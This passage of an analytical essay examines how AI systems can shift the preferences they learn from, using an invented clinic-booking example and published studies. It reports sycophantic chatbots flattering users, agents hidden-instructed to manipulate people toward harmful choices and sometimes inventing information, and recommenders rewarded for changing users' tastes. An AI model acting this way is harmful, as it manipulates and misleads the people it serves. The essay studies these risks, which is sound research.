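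The closest case with real users is a large randomised experiment on an online platform, reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). The platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good, which changed how users behaved, and the recommender learned from that behaviour. It then showed people more of some categories of content and less of others, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers argue that their evidence helps to distinguish the effect of the recommender's adaptation from the effects of persuasion or novelty.

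Here a real system treated behaviour its own platform had induced as information about what users like. It is less clear that their preferences changed. The paper suggests using such campaigns to discover "latent preferences", and if users already had those tastes, the recommender learned something true about them. In addition, the effect began with increased exposure, not the loss of an option.

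### Agreeable chatbots and human company

Experiments with people show that talking to an AI can change what they want even when they lose no options. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 participants, of sycophantic chatbots, which affirm the user's views and reasoning.

In the first study, people said they looked for understanding and validation much more from those close to them than from an AI. In the second, people who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot rated it higher on understanding and validation than others rated a neutral one, but rated its practical advice about the same. In the third, 592 people had one such conversation and then imagined raising the problem with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot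 expected that being understood would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation.

The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those in the chatbot groups had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as willing to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70), although they did not spend significantly less time with other people.

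They did not feel significantly less understood by other people either. But the chatbot scored within 0.13 points of the people in their lives on this measure, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group, and Ibrahim and colleagues think this narrower gap explains much of the lower satisfaction. Unlike the fox's grapes, friends and family were as available as before, but they seem to have become less satisfying by comparison with something easier. If the clinic's chat service agreed with everything Ana said, she might likewise become less satisfied with her doctor while she could still book one, and the closure would then look like less of a loss before it happened.

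The satisfaction result warrants some caution. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the group that used no chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly scores compare one chatbot with another. Part of the difference could come from the neutral chatbot helping people.

In Study 5, 500 people talked briefly with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

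People made these choices between options they had just tried and could still have, but the choices do not show that anyone's preference had changed. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not train a model on the answers. If a company did, and trained a single chatbot to suit the majority, the other 45.4 percent would get a style they had passed over. If the company then withdrew the other versions, its later records would include no choices made when people could still reject that style.

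### Agents with instructions to manipulate

Unlike the sycophantic chatbots, some of the AI agents in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) were given a particular outcome to promote. The 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an agent. The neutral agent tried to help them. One manipulative agent had hidden instructions to push them towards a harmful option, and another had both hidden instructions and a set of established psychological tactics.

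In the financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases with the plain manipulative agent and 28.3 percent with the neutral one, according to the paper's results section, though its abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent. In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3 and 12.8 percent. The agent with psychological tactics caused about as many harmful switches as the plain manipulative agent. At least three-quarters of participants in every manipulative group still described their agent as helpful.

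Ratings can therefore change a lot in one conversation while all the options remain open. Some of that change may have been in people's beliefs, because the agent with tactics occasionally made up information, and someone who believes a false claim about a product may still want the same things from a product. A value learner that recorded only the ratings could not distinguish changed beliefs from changed preferences.

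The agents manipulated people because the researchers had told them to, so this experiment does not test whether training would teach agents to manipulate. Williams and colleagues tested that, but on simulated users. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a chatbot could learn to shift real people's ratings for reward, but neither shows this happening.

### Predicting people who change on their own

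People also change their answers when no AI is trying to influence them, and this affects how well a system can learn from them. Keswani and colleagues found that participants often gave different answers to the same question about kidney patients. The researchers also built models to predict each person's choices, and grouped people by how consistently they answered repeated questions and how much the pattern behind their choices shifted between sessions.

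One type of model, fitted separately to each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. For a language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. In three of four tests, error for the doubly unstable group also grew with the time since training. Random answers would raise the error rate but wouldn't make it grow over time, so the growth suggests that these people's views were shifting, unless they were also getting more careless.

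A company that saw its predictions getting worse would probably retrain on newer answers. This is sensible maintenance, but it is also how a model would come to replace what Ana wanted before the closure with what she wants after it. The company cannot tell from a rising error rate why people have changed. Some of the participants gradually relied on fewer facts about the patients, and Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A model should follow the change only in the second case.

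### From choice to preference to welfare

A recommender that predicted every choice correctly might still not benefit its users. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders lacks a sound account of why correct predictions should benefit users. Researchers commonly describe a recommender as estimating users' preferences and then finding items that are good for them based on those estimates. Khosrowi and Beck observe that this description also serves as a moral justification, on the view that an outcome is better for people the more it satisfies their preferences.

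Critics object that the field has no coherent view of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. They think it relies on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

The justification requires inferring what people prefer from what they choose, and then what is good for them from what they prefer. The first inference fails for Ana's forced chat bookings, and the second may fail if she adapts to the closure. If a recommender helps create the preferences it predicts, its predictions could be accurate whether or not the change in preferences was good for anyone.

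The same gap affects the experiments on influence. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues use "preferences" for whatever explains a user's behaviour at the moment, and admit this does not capture long-term preferences well. Sabour and colleagues decided in advance which option in each scenario was best. Williams and colleagues counted encouragement to take drugs as harmful even when the simulated user liked it. Few people would dispute these judgements, but they came from the researchers, not the ratings.

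Khosrowi and Beck's criticism does not show that recommenders make people worse off. A platform could also defend its recommender as a way to save people time searching, without claiming to know what is good for them. That defence would be weak at the clinic, where the system decides whether a doctor is available.

### The missing experiment

A study in which a system takes an option away from real people and is then trained on those who adjusted has not turned up. One may exist, perhaps inside a company with little reason to publish it. The published studies cover the links separately, or together only in simulation:

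| Study | Options narrowed? | Preferences moved? | System learned from the result? | Training rewarded the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2022 simulation | yes | simulated users only | yes | yes |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | yes, by choosing each article | simulated users only | yes | yes |
| Williams and colleagues, booking task | by a fault, not by the chatbot | not measured | yes | yes |
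| *SimUSER* | yes | simulated users only | no | no |
| *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* | not the mechanism studied | unclear | yes | not tested |
| Shi and colleagues, assigned listeners | for five minutes | yes | no | no |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | no | yes | no | no |
| Sabour and colleagues | no | ratings moved | no | no |
| Keswani and colleagues | no | yes, but not because of an AI | yes | no |

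Large platforms could already run part of the missing study. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group's recommendations included more titles from one category, such as a particular language, and fewer from outside it. The researchers wanted to check a model of how recommendations affect viewing, not whether anyone's taste changed. Longer follow-up and a few questions about taste would have made it a test of the first two links.

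A fuller experiment could use something less serious than medical care, such as language lessons from either a human tutor or a chatbot. Every student could use both for the first four weeks, to give the researchers a record of real choices. The researchers would then randomly assign the students to three groups for eight weeks. The first group would keep both options, and the second would lose the tutor. The third would keep the tutor but also have to take as many chatbot lessons as the second group. Comparing the second and third groups would help separate the effect of losing the tutor from the effect of getting used to the chatbot. At the end, everyone could have their old tutor back without any effort.

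During the eight weeks, the researchers would ask students which kind of lesson they preferred and, separately, whether they wanted the tutor to be available. If only the students who had lost the tutor came to prefer the chatbot, and they went back to the tutor when they could, this would be good evidence of adaptation. If the preferences of the students with extra chatbot lessons changed just as much, experience would more likely explain the change.

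The researchers would then train the same learner separately on each group's records and have it decide whether new students should get a tutor. They would give it the correct list of options for every choice, so that it could not mistake a missing tutor for a rejected one. If the learner decided against a tutor only when trained on students who had lost theirs, it would have counted the effects of one closure as a reason for another.

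To test whether training rewards the change in students' preferences, researchers would have to let the learner control the closures for several new groups of students and retrain it on their satisfaction each time. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits its influence if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where its actions did not affect users' preferences. Researchers can't create that world with real students, but they could fit a simulation to the earlier results, switch off the changes in preference and train the learner again. If the learner removed the tutor only when preferences could change, that would show that training rewarded the removal because of the change.

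The first stage would need only about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly what Ibrahim and colleagues found for social satisfaction. Letting the learner control the closures would take many more people, and Williams and colleagues cite cost and ethics as obstacles to repeated training on real users. Volunteers might reasonably agree to lose a language tutor for eight weeks, but researchers could not take away their doctors, so even a clear result would leave some doubt about how patients like Ana would respond.

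## Choosing which preferences to serve: before, after or without the change

Even a perfect experiment would show only how a closure changes patients. The designers of Ana's booking system would still have to decide whether it should serve the preferences she had before the closure, those she has after it, or those she would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing. One is the real-time objective, which scores each week by the preferences Ana has in that week. A system following this rule closes in-person booking if it counts at least 14 weeks.

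### Eight rules at one clinic

The invented numbers are the same as before. Ana initially rates a visit at 10 and a chat at 2, and a closure changes these ratings to 3 and 7 from the sixth week. An open clinic gives her a visit in four weeks out of ten, which is worth 5.2 a week by her original ratings and 5.4 by her adapted ones. A closed clinic is worth 2 a week by her original ratings and 7 by her adapted ones.

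The final-reward rule scores the whole period by Ana's preferences at the end, on the theory that people judge best in hindsight. But a system that follows this rule can influence what those final preferences are. Once the horizon is long enough for her to adapt, a closure scores 7 for every week, including the five she hated, and immediately beats open booking. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them.

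The initial-reward rule scores every week by the preferences Ana had at the start, so it keeps booking open. A company does something similar when it learns a reward function once and then trains a system to maximise it. The natural-shifts rule scores each week by the preferences she would have had that week if the system had done nothing (the no-interference baseline). The two rules agree if her preferences would have stayed the same without the system. If she would have come to like chat more anyway, perhaps because her friends use it, only the natural-shifts rule accounts for that.

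Under the constrained real-time rule, the system scores each week by Ana's current preferences, but it may use only policies that let her preferences develop as they would have without the system. That excludes any closure long enough to change her preferences. The rule would allow a four-week closure, which would score 2 a week instead of 5.2. Under the myopic rule, the system considers only the coming week, and keeps booking open because 5.2 is more than 2. Under the privileged-reward rule, it uses whichever preferences the designers consider correct, so the result depends on which ones they pick.

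Under the last rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, a policy passes only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function Ana could come to have. The system then picks a passing policy whose score under one of these reward functions can't be raised without lowering its score under another. Closing in-person booking fails because, by Ana's original preferences, it is worth 2 a week, compared with 5.2 for doing nothing.

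| Rule | Preferences that score a policy | Booking open, Ana not adapted | Booking already closed, Ana adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | those she has each week | closes it if it counts 14 weeks or more | leaves it closed |
| Final reward | those she has at the end | closes it if she has time to adapt | leaves it closed |
| Initial reward | those she has at the start | keeps it open | leaves it closed |
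| Natural shifts | those she would have without the system | keeps it open | leaves it closed |
| Constrained real-time | those she has each week, with no influence allowed | keeps it open | leaves it closed |
| Myopic | those she has this week | keeps it open | leaves it closed |
| Privileged reward | those the designers pick | keeps it open if they pick the original ones | reopens it if they pick the original ones |
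| Unanimity | all those she could come to have | keeps it open | leaves it closed |

The last column covers the case where a manager closed booking and Ana adapted before the clinic installed the system. "The start" and "doing nothing" then both refer to a closed clinic, which she now rates above an open one. So the five rules that reliably protect an open clinic protect a closed one just as firmly. The only system that reopens booking is one whose designers have already decided that Ana's original preferences should count.

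Applying the initial-reward rule to records from before the closure would be sensible where such records exist. But it would mean choosing which preferences to favor and deciding how far back to go.

The unanimity rule can also reject a change that a person wants now. Suppose the clinic hires another doctor, so that Ana can have a visit in five weeks out of ten. The average rises from 5.2 to 6 by her original ratings but falls from 5.4 to 5 by the adapted ratings, so the rule rejects the change. Ana has never adapted and may never do so, but preferences she would have only if the system closed booking are enough to block the change. The rule would accept a faster chat service that raised the value of a chat by one point on both scales. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's preferences as a would-be cook and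 as a would-be teacher differ on which career is better, but both rank either career above staying stuck, so the rule lets the system encourage either.

### When losing an option is good for someone

Suppose the booking page also lets Ana reorder sleeping tablets, enough for four weeks in every ten. She rates a week with tablets at 10 and a week without them at 2. The system removes the reorder button. Ana sleeps badly for five weeks and complains. From the sixth week she sleeps well without tablets, notices she is no longer groggy in the mornings, and rates a week without tablets at 7 and a week with them at 3. When the clinic offers to restore the button, she declines, and her doctor thinks she is right.

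The ratings match those in the closure example, so each rule gives the same result. The real-time and final-reward rules, which wrongly closed in-person booking, now remove the button, which Ana is later glad of. The initial-reward, natural-shifts, constrained, myopic and unanimity rules keep the button, so she keeps her old preference for tablets. The privileged-reward rule gets both cases right only if the designers pick her original ratings for doctors and her later ratings for tablets, which requires them to judge both cases beforehand. Even then, it may be wrong to remove the button without asking her.

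Carroll and colleagues make this argument with Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's nudges, two cases with the same mathematical model. Assume that Bob should be left alone and Diana should be nudged. If a system might face either case, any rule based only on the model must treat both the same way and so get one wrong. One could object that a fuller model would distinguish the cases. They reply that designers cannot hope to include everything that matters morally. This is probably true in general, but a clinic could at least record missed illnesses and groggy mornings. It would then judge the two removals partly by their effects on Ana's health rather than by her ratings alone.

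### Reward lock-in

The rules that keep the tablets illustrate what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, in which a system keeps a person's reward function from changing as it otherwise would. In their example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. Training the chatbot to satisfy the preferences he has at that point may lead it to encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Retraining on newer answers may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has kept from changing will express the same ones again.

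A system can even remove options to prevent a change in preferences. In the Overcooked example, a robot that maximised real-time reward could gain by blocking the plates. Carroll and colleagues also consider a robot that scores everything by its partner's initial preferences. The partner cares only about plates, but wanders into a corner of the kitchen and sees that carrying an onion back would be easy and help the team. The robot gains by blocking the onions, because delivering one would make the partner like onions more and then spend time on a job that has no value under their initial preferences. A booking system that scored Ana's weeks by her original love of visits could gain by hiding an improved chat service from her, in case she came to like it.

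The initial-reward rule does not reliably keep people as they were, either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant following the rule encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. The assistant keeps pushing him because every step is still a success by his initial preferences.

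Old preferences can also go out of date because the system has changed what they are about. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will fit badly with circumstances that an AI system creates, since words such as "honesty" change meaning in practice when millions of people write with AI. When Ana rated visits at 10, a visit meant telling the doctor her whole story. If the doctor now reads a summary of her chats first, the old rating may no longer apply. The paper also argues that retraining on new preference data cannot solve this, because people express the new preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong for the clinic, which could describe the new kind of visit and ask Ana to rate it.

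### Scoring by the answer she would have given

Armstrong and colleagues propose a general method for stopping a system from steering what it learns. They illustrate it with an envelope that contains a reward function. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. It loses that control if it is told to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put a note in the envelope, but the note isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

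To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy π and define the probability that a reward function R is the right one in a possible world μ as

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h)

The sum runs over every complete history h of actions and observations, and P(R | h) is the probability that the original learning process would give R after that history. So the right reward function in each world is the one the learner would have reached there by following the default policy. The agent's actual actions can only help it find out which world it is in.

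Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in the small grid where an agent can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. Their default policy was to walk straight to the mother. They trained each agent 1,000 times and scored the resulting behaviour by the mother's answer:

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
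| Both doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Sure to agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the counterfactual agent knows what the mother would say, so it goes to the money without asking her. When both parents would say doctor, it fetches the stethoscope. When they answer independently, it goes to the mother, even though the father is nearer.

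The method did what its designers wanted, but the results cannot show that the mother was the right parent to ask, because the default policy asks her and the score treats her answer as correct.

Designers at the clinic would face the same choice. If their default policy is to keep booking open for a year and then send Ana a questionnaire, closing booking cannot change the answer the system uses. But they could instead choose a default policy of closing booking and asking her in the sixth week. That process would be just as immune to steering, yet the system would take her adapted ratings as correct and close booking, because 7 is more than 5.4. The method removes the incentive to influence Ana's answer, but it doesn't settle whether to use the preferences she has with booking open or those she forms after it closes.

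### Estimating what she would have wanted

If the designers choose the open clinic as their default, they need to know what Ana would have wanted there, which nobody can observe directly once booking has closed. The best evidence would come from keeping booking open for a randomly chosen group of patients. Suppose that after a year, 60 percent of that group prefer the doctor, compared with 35 percent of patients who lost in-person booking. Leaving aside chance differences between the groups, the closure has lowered the share who prefer the doctor by 25 percentage points.

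We can infer less from this about Ana, who is among the 65 percent in the closed group who prefer chat. If the closure made nobody keener on doctors, 25 of every 65 such patients would have preferred the doctor had booking stayed open. If reactance made some patients keener on doctors, sour grapes must have affected more of the others, and the figure could be as high as 60 out of 65. The chance that a randomly chosen patient who prefers chat in the closed group would otherwise have preferred the doctor is therefore between 38 and 92 percent. Ana's old bookings could narrow that range.

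The comparison could also be misleading, because closing booking for half the patients frees doctors for the other half. Those patients then get more visits than they would in an ordinary open clinic, and may come to prefer doctors more strongly as a result.

A clinic with no such group would have to rely on a model of how preferences develop. Carroll and colleagues outline one way to build it, in which researchers find people in many different states of mind, learn a reward function for each state, and use records of people over time to estimate how they move between states. The method assumes that people in the same state share a reward function and tend to change in the same ways. It also needs records that cover the changes in question, so a company that had closed in-person booking everywhere could not learn from its own recent data what patients want when it is available.

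Before estimating anything, someone has to define "doing nothing". If the clinic switched off its booking system, patients might go back to phoning a receptionist, or might be unable to book at all. Carroll and colleagues face the same problem in their clickbait example. They count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran let the comparison vary with the setting, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. Such a comparison is often more informative than comparing the system with nothing, but it also depends on a view of what good influence looks like.

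### What the baseline is worth

Even a perfect estimate of the baseline would miss some kinds of influence. In the clickbait example, users who see only ordinary news would rate clickbait highly, because they have not yet learned to distrust it. The natural-shifts rule scores everything by these users' preferences, so a system that follows it serves clickbait at every step. A chat service that flattered Ana might also pass, if a version of Ana who had never used it would have enjoyed the flattery.

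The baseline is least useful when people have already adapted to deprivation, like the women Nussbaum met near Mahabubnagar. A health assistant that followed the natural-shifts rule would gain little by telling them their water was unsafe, and the constrained rule would forbid it from doing so, because the news would change what they wanted. Kanwal and Tran consider a no-intervention baseline appropriate for limiting manipulation, but insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence.

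This suggests a narrower use for the baseline, which is to limit what a system can count as a success. If Ana becomes more satisfied because the closure changed her, the system should not count the increase. Nor could it count her later satisfaction without the tablets, so the case for removing them would have to come from Ana or her doctor. That drawback seems acceptable. The health assistant could still tell the women about their water, as long as it does so because the water is making them ill, and not because they will be easier to please afterwards.

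### Preferences about how to change

People also have views about how their own preferences should develop. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when someone with racist instincts wishes to be rid of them. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences form. For instance, a man might want to enjoy exercise but object to an app that makes him enjoy it by frightening him about his heart.

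Before closing anything, the clinic could ask Ana whether it should count her later preference if she comes to like chat because she finds it useful, and whether it should if she comes to like chat because she has given up hope of a doctor. She could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second. Her answers would distinguish two changes that her ratings of visits and chats cannot.

Designers might try to count Ana's objection as a penalty in the score. Over a year, the closure beats open booking by 68.6 points on the real-time objective, so a penalty of 70 points would prevent it. Over ten years, the closure leads by 911 points, and the same penalty would be too small to prevent it. If she means that nobody should change her in this way, a prohibition would express her view better than any fixed penalty.

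Preferences about change have weaknesses too. Someone who has learned to be obedient may sincerely want to become more so, like the wife who did not want to wash the dishes. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also question proposals, such as Harsanyi's, to serve the preferences people would have after calm, well-informed reflection, because people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

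Nora Ammann states the general requirement in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. If people's values can change, and only some changes are legitimate, then an AI system should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. This standard is useful for judging the eight rules because several look safe only if we ignore the requirement not to prevent legitimate changes. The constrained rule would never give Ana sour grapes, but it would also prevent the change that frees her from sleeping tablets.

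Designers who adopt the requirement must still say which changes are legitimate. One plausible test is how far the person directs the change. By that test, Ana's request that the clinic withhold her tablets is legitimate, and a closure she never agreed to is suspect. But suppose that a week after making the request, she demands the tablets back. Both the request and the demand are her own, so the clinic cannot use this test to decide which to follow.

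### Limits on the path preferences take

Kanwal and Tran suggest regulating how preferences develop over time instead of measuring them at one chosen moment. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints. Four concern the preference changes themselves, and the fifth requires the system to preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want.

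The bounded influence constraint compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy. It limits both the total difference over the period and the difference at any one time. If we measure the difference by adding the changes in Ana's two ratings, adaptation changes her rating of a visit by 7 points and her rating of a chat by 5, for a total of 12. A limit below 12 on the difference at any one time would therefore rule out the closure. It would also rule out her recovery from the tablets, unless the designers chose a baseline in which a good doctor helped her stop taking them.

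As written, the formula has two problems. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each time to control how fast preferences change, but it controls how far they are from the baseline, so a sudden jump of 11 points would pass while a slow drift of 13 would eventually fail. The formula also compares averages, so if a closure were equally likely to weaken or strengthen Ana's preference for doctors, the two possibilities could cancel out, giving a measured influence of zero even though she was certain to change. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would fix the second problem.

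Reflective endorsement requires that people not regret the overall course of events when they look back from their final preferences. It shares the weakness of the final-reward rule, since Ana, once adapted, prefers the closed clinic by 7 to 5.4 and so does not regret the closure. Inner coherence limits conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Like Bovens's criterion, it would no longer detect a problem once Ana had also stopped believing in physical examinations.

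The remaining constraint, epistemic integrity, would cover her case at that point. It forbids policies expected to make people more mistaken about facts that affect what they want. If patients who lose in-person booking start to think that a chat can detect a lump as well as an examination, the closure violates the constraint, however content they are. The clinic could check this by asking patients a few factual questions before and after the closure. But the check would miss a patient whose beliefs all stay accurate but who stops caring about seeing a doctor.

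Together the constraints cover more than any of the eight rules. Kanwal and Tran offer them as a sketch and leave others to choose the baseline, measures and limits that determine whether the closure is allowed.

### Could Elster's and Colburn's tests serve as filters?

A system could instead keep learning from Ana's current preferences but filter out those that fail a test for adaptation. Elster's test is whether her old preference returns when the clinic restores the lost option. This separates the two cases that the eight rules could not, if Ana goes back to the doctor when booking reopens and declines the tablets when the button returns. The ratings in both cases were the same until then, so the test works only because the clinic restored the options.

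This test would sometimes reject good changes. A woman who has happily stopped smoking may start again if someone leaves cigarettes in the house. Her old preference has returned, so the test would class her contentment without cigarettes as only an adaptation. The test would also accept resignation that had become a habit.

Colburn's test is whether a preference would survive the person's learning what caused it. The clinic could tell a random half of its patients that people often turn against services they have lost, and then ask all the patients which service they prefer. If 65 percent of the uninformed patients preferred chat and only 50 percent of the informed ones did, covert influence could explain the difference, but so could politeness, if some patients took the message as a hint about what the clinic wanted to hear. The test gives the right result for the tablets, because Ana knows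 exactly why she stopped taking them and that knowledge does not bring the old preference back.

Ordinary booking records are not enough to run either test. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rational they are from behaviour without making assumptions about value. A filter that used only Ana's bookings would face a similar problem, because learning and resignation can produce the same bookings.

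A filter would also change a system's incentives. If a preference counts only when it persists after the removed option is restored, a system with a long horizon does better by delaying that test until patients' habits have set. If a preference counts only when patients know its cause, the system does better by telling them frankly about each option it removes and letting them resign themselves to the loss. People outside the system should therefore decide when to run the tests and how to word them, and should keep the pass rate out of the system's score.

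If the clinic disregards a preference, it needs something to use in its place. For Ana, it can use her old bookings without being certain that they should count. If it treats her original and adapted ratings as being on the same scale, reopening scores higher once the original ratings get more than a third of the weight. The clinic has no such records for her daughter, so if it disregarded her liking for chat, it would still have to find out what she would choose if a doctor were available.

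## Protecting options instead of serving current preferences

The clinic could also judge the system by what Ana is able to do, instead of deciding which of her preferences to trust. Her ability to get a physical examination within a week does not depend on her still wanting one, so a system judged this way gains nothing when she adapts. Sen and Nussbaum made the philosophical case for judging institutions like this, and several groups of researchers have tried to make it usable for designers.

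### Capabilities as something to measure

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, evaluate tools that answer questions about sexual and reproductive health. They separate the tool (a resource) from the conditions that determine whether someone can use it, such as stigma or low health literacy. They also ask what the tool enables a person to do, and what she actually does. Twelve people tried a specialised chatbot, ChatGPT and Google Search. The same features, including tone and how a tool presented its sources, widened what some participants could do and narrowed it for others. A sample of twelve is enough to show that an average usability score can hide such differences, but not how common they are.

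At the clinic, an auditor could measure how long patients wait for a visit, how many know they can book one, and how many could get there. The auditor could also try to book a visit. Counting visits would be a mistake. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) stresses in its account of Nussbaum that people may leave a capability unused. Empty appointments might mean that patients prefer chat, or that they can't get to the clinic because the last bus leaves at four.

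In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) add conditions on how a system treats people. They say a system benefits someone when it helps her advance her own plans while respecting her rights, and they contrast this with paternalism, deception and domination. On this view, Ana may have a complaint about a closure imposed on her, even if she ends up healthy and content.

### Penalties for putting states out of reach

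AI safety researchers came to options through a different problem, the damage a machine may do on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the system's reward at each step:

r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the system has brought about, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how much that matters. Their own measure, relative reachability, is

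d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over every state y in the set S. R(x; y) is 1 if the system can certainly get from x to y and 0 if it cannot, and designers can reduce it when getting to y takes longer. Suppose only two outcomes matter, a visit and a chat, and closing in-person booking is permanent. The reachability of a visit then falls from 1 to 0 while that of a chat stays at 1, so the penalty is β/2.

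The system's behavior depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a robot with this baseline takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the system never acted, a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase may then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

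Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. This avoided both problems in their grid worlds, but it penalizes the closure only once, while a system that scores Ana's current ratings gains from the closure every week after she adapts. The method also gives no penalty for leaving booking closed after a manager has closed it.

A more serious problem for the clinic is that R describes what the system can bring about. If the booking system can reopen the page at any time, a visit remains reachable and, without discounting, the penalty is zero, even though Ana can't reopen the page herself. A related measure, attainable utility, is based on how well the system could do on a range of other goals. It penalises gains as well as losses, so reopening the service could itself incur a penalty.

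### What her own actions can change

Empowerment puts the person into the formula. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 as

max I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the mutual information between a person's action A and the later state S′, or how many bits we learn about the state by knowing the action. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways she could choose her actions. If every action has a certain and distinct result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results. In a week when a doctor is free, Ana's empowerment is one bit if the clinic is open, because she can bring about either a visit or a chat, and zero if it is closed. The calculation does not include her opinion of doctors, so a system that maximised her empowerment would have the same reason to reopen booking after she had adapted as before.

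The maximum is hard to compute outside toy problems. Recent work often uses effective empowerment instead, which is the mutual information under the choices a person actually makes. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used it to train coding assistants. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of a programmer's text is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch of i tokens (short pieces of text) for which

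−log π(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Here π is the model's probability estimate and η is a threshold. The assistant fills in what the programmer would almost certainly have written and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. The programmers accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 percent from the other assistant, and deleted less of what they had accepted. With a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 percent over a standard fine-tuned assistant. This is good evidence that designers can train an assistant to leave decisions to its user without first learning what the user wants. However, all the tasks were competition-style programming problems,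 and nobody lost an option.

In the clinic example, adaptation affects the measure again if it is based on the choices patients actually make instead of those they could make. Suppose Ana picks the doctor 80 percent of the time when both services are open. Her effective empowerment is then 0.72 bits. If she adapts and picks the doctor only 2 percent of the time, it falls to 0.14 bits, so reopening booking seems to give her very little. A patient who always picked the doctor would score zero, the same as one with no choice.

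Ellis and colleagues expect future assistants to take predictable actions on people's behalf. After the closure, Ana's next chat is highly predictable, so such an assistant would book it for her and might keep booking chats after the doctor came back.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this by counting the goals a person might have, whether or not she has them now. For each possible goal g, C(g) is roughly the probability that she would reach it if she tried, discounted for delay. Her power in bits is

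I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

They prove that the exponent must be greater than 1 if the measure is to favour reliable options, and they argue for 2. With both services always available, Ana again has one bit of power. Suppose a doctor is free in only four weeks out of ten, and she has to ask before knowing whether she will get a visit. Looking one week ahead, the visit adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the sum, and her power is log₂ 1.16, or 0.21 bits. Closing booking reduces that to zero, whatever she has come to want. A clinic that began measuring only when it proposed the closure would miss the larger loss, from 1 bit to 0.21, that happened when visits became scarce.

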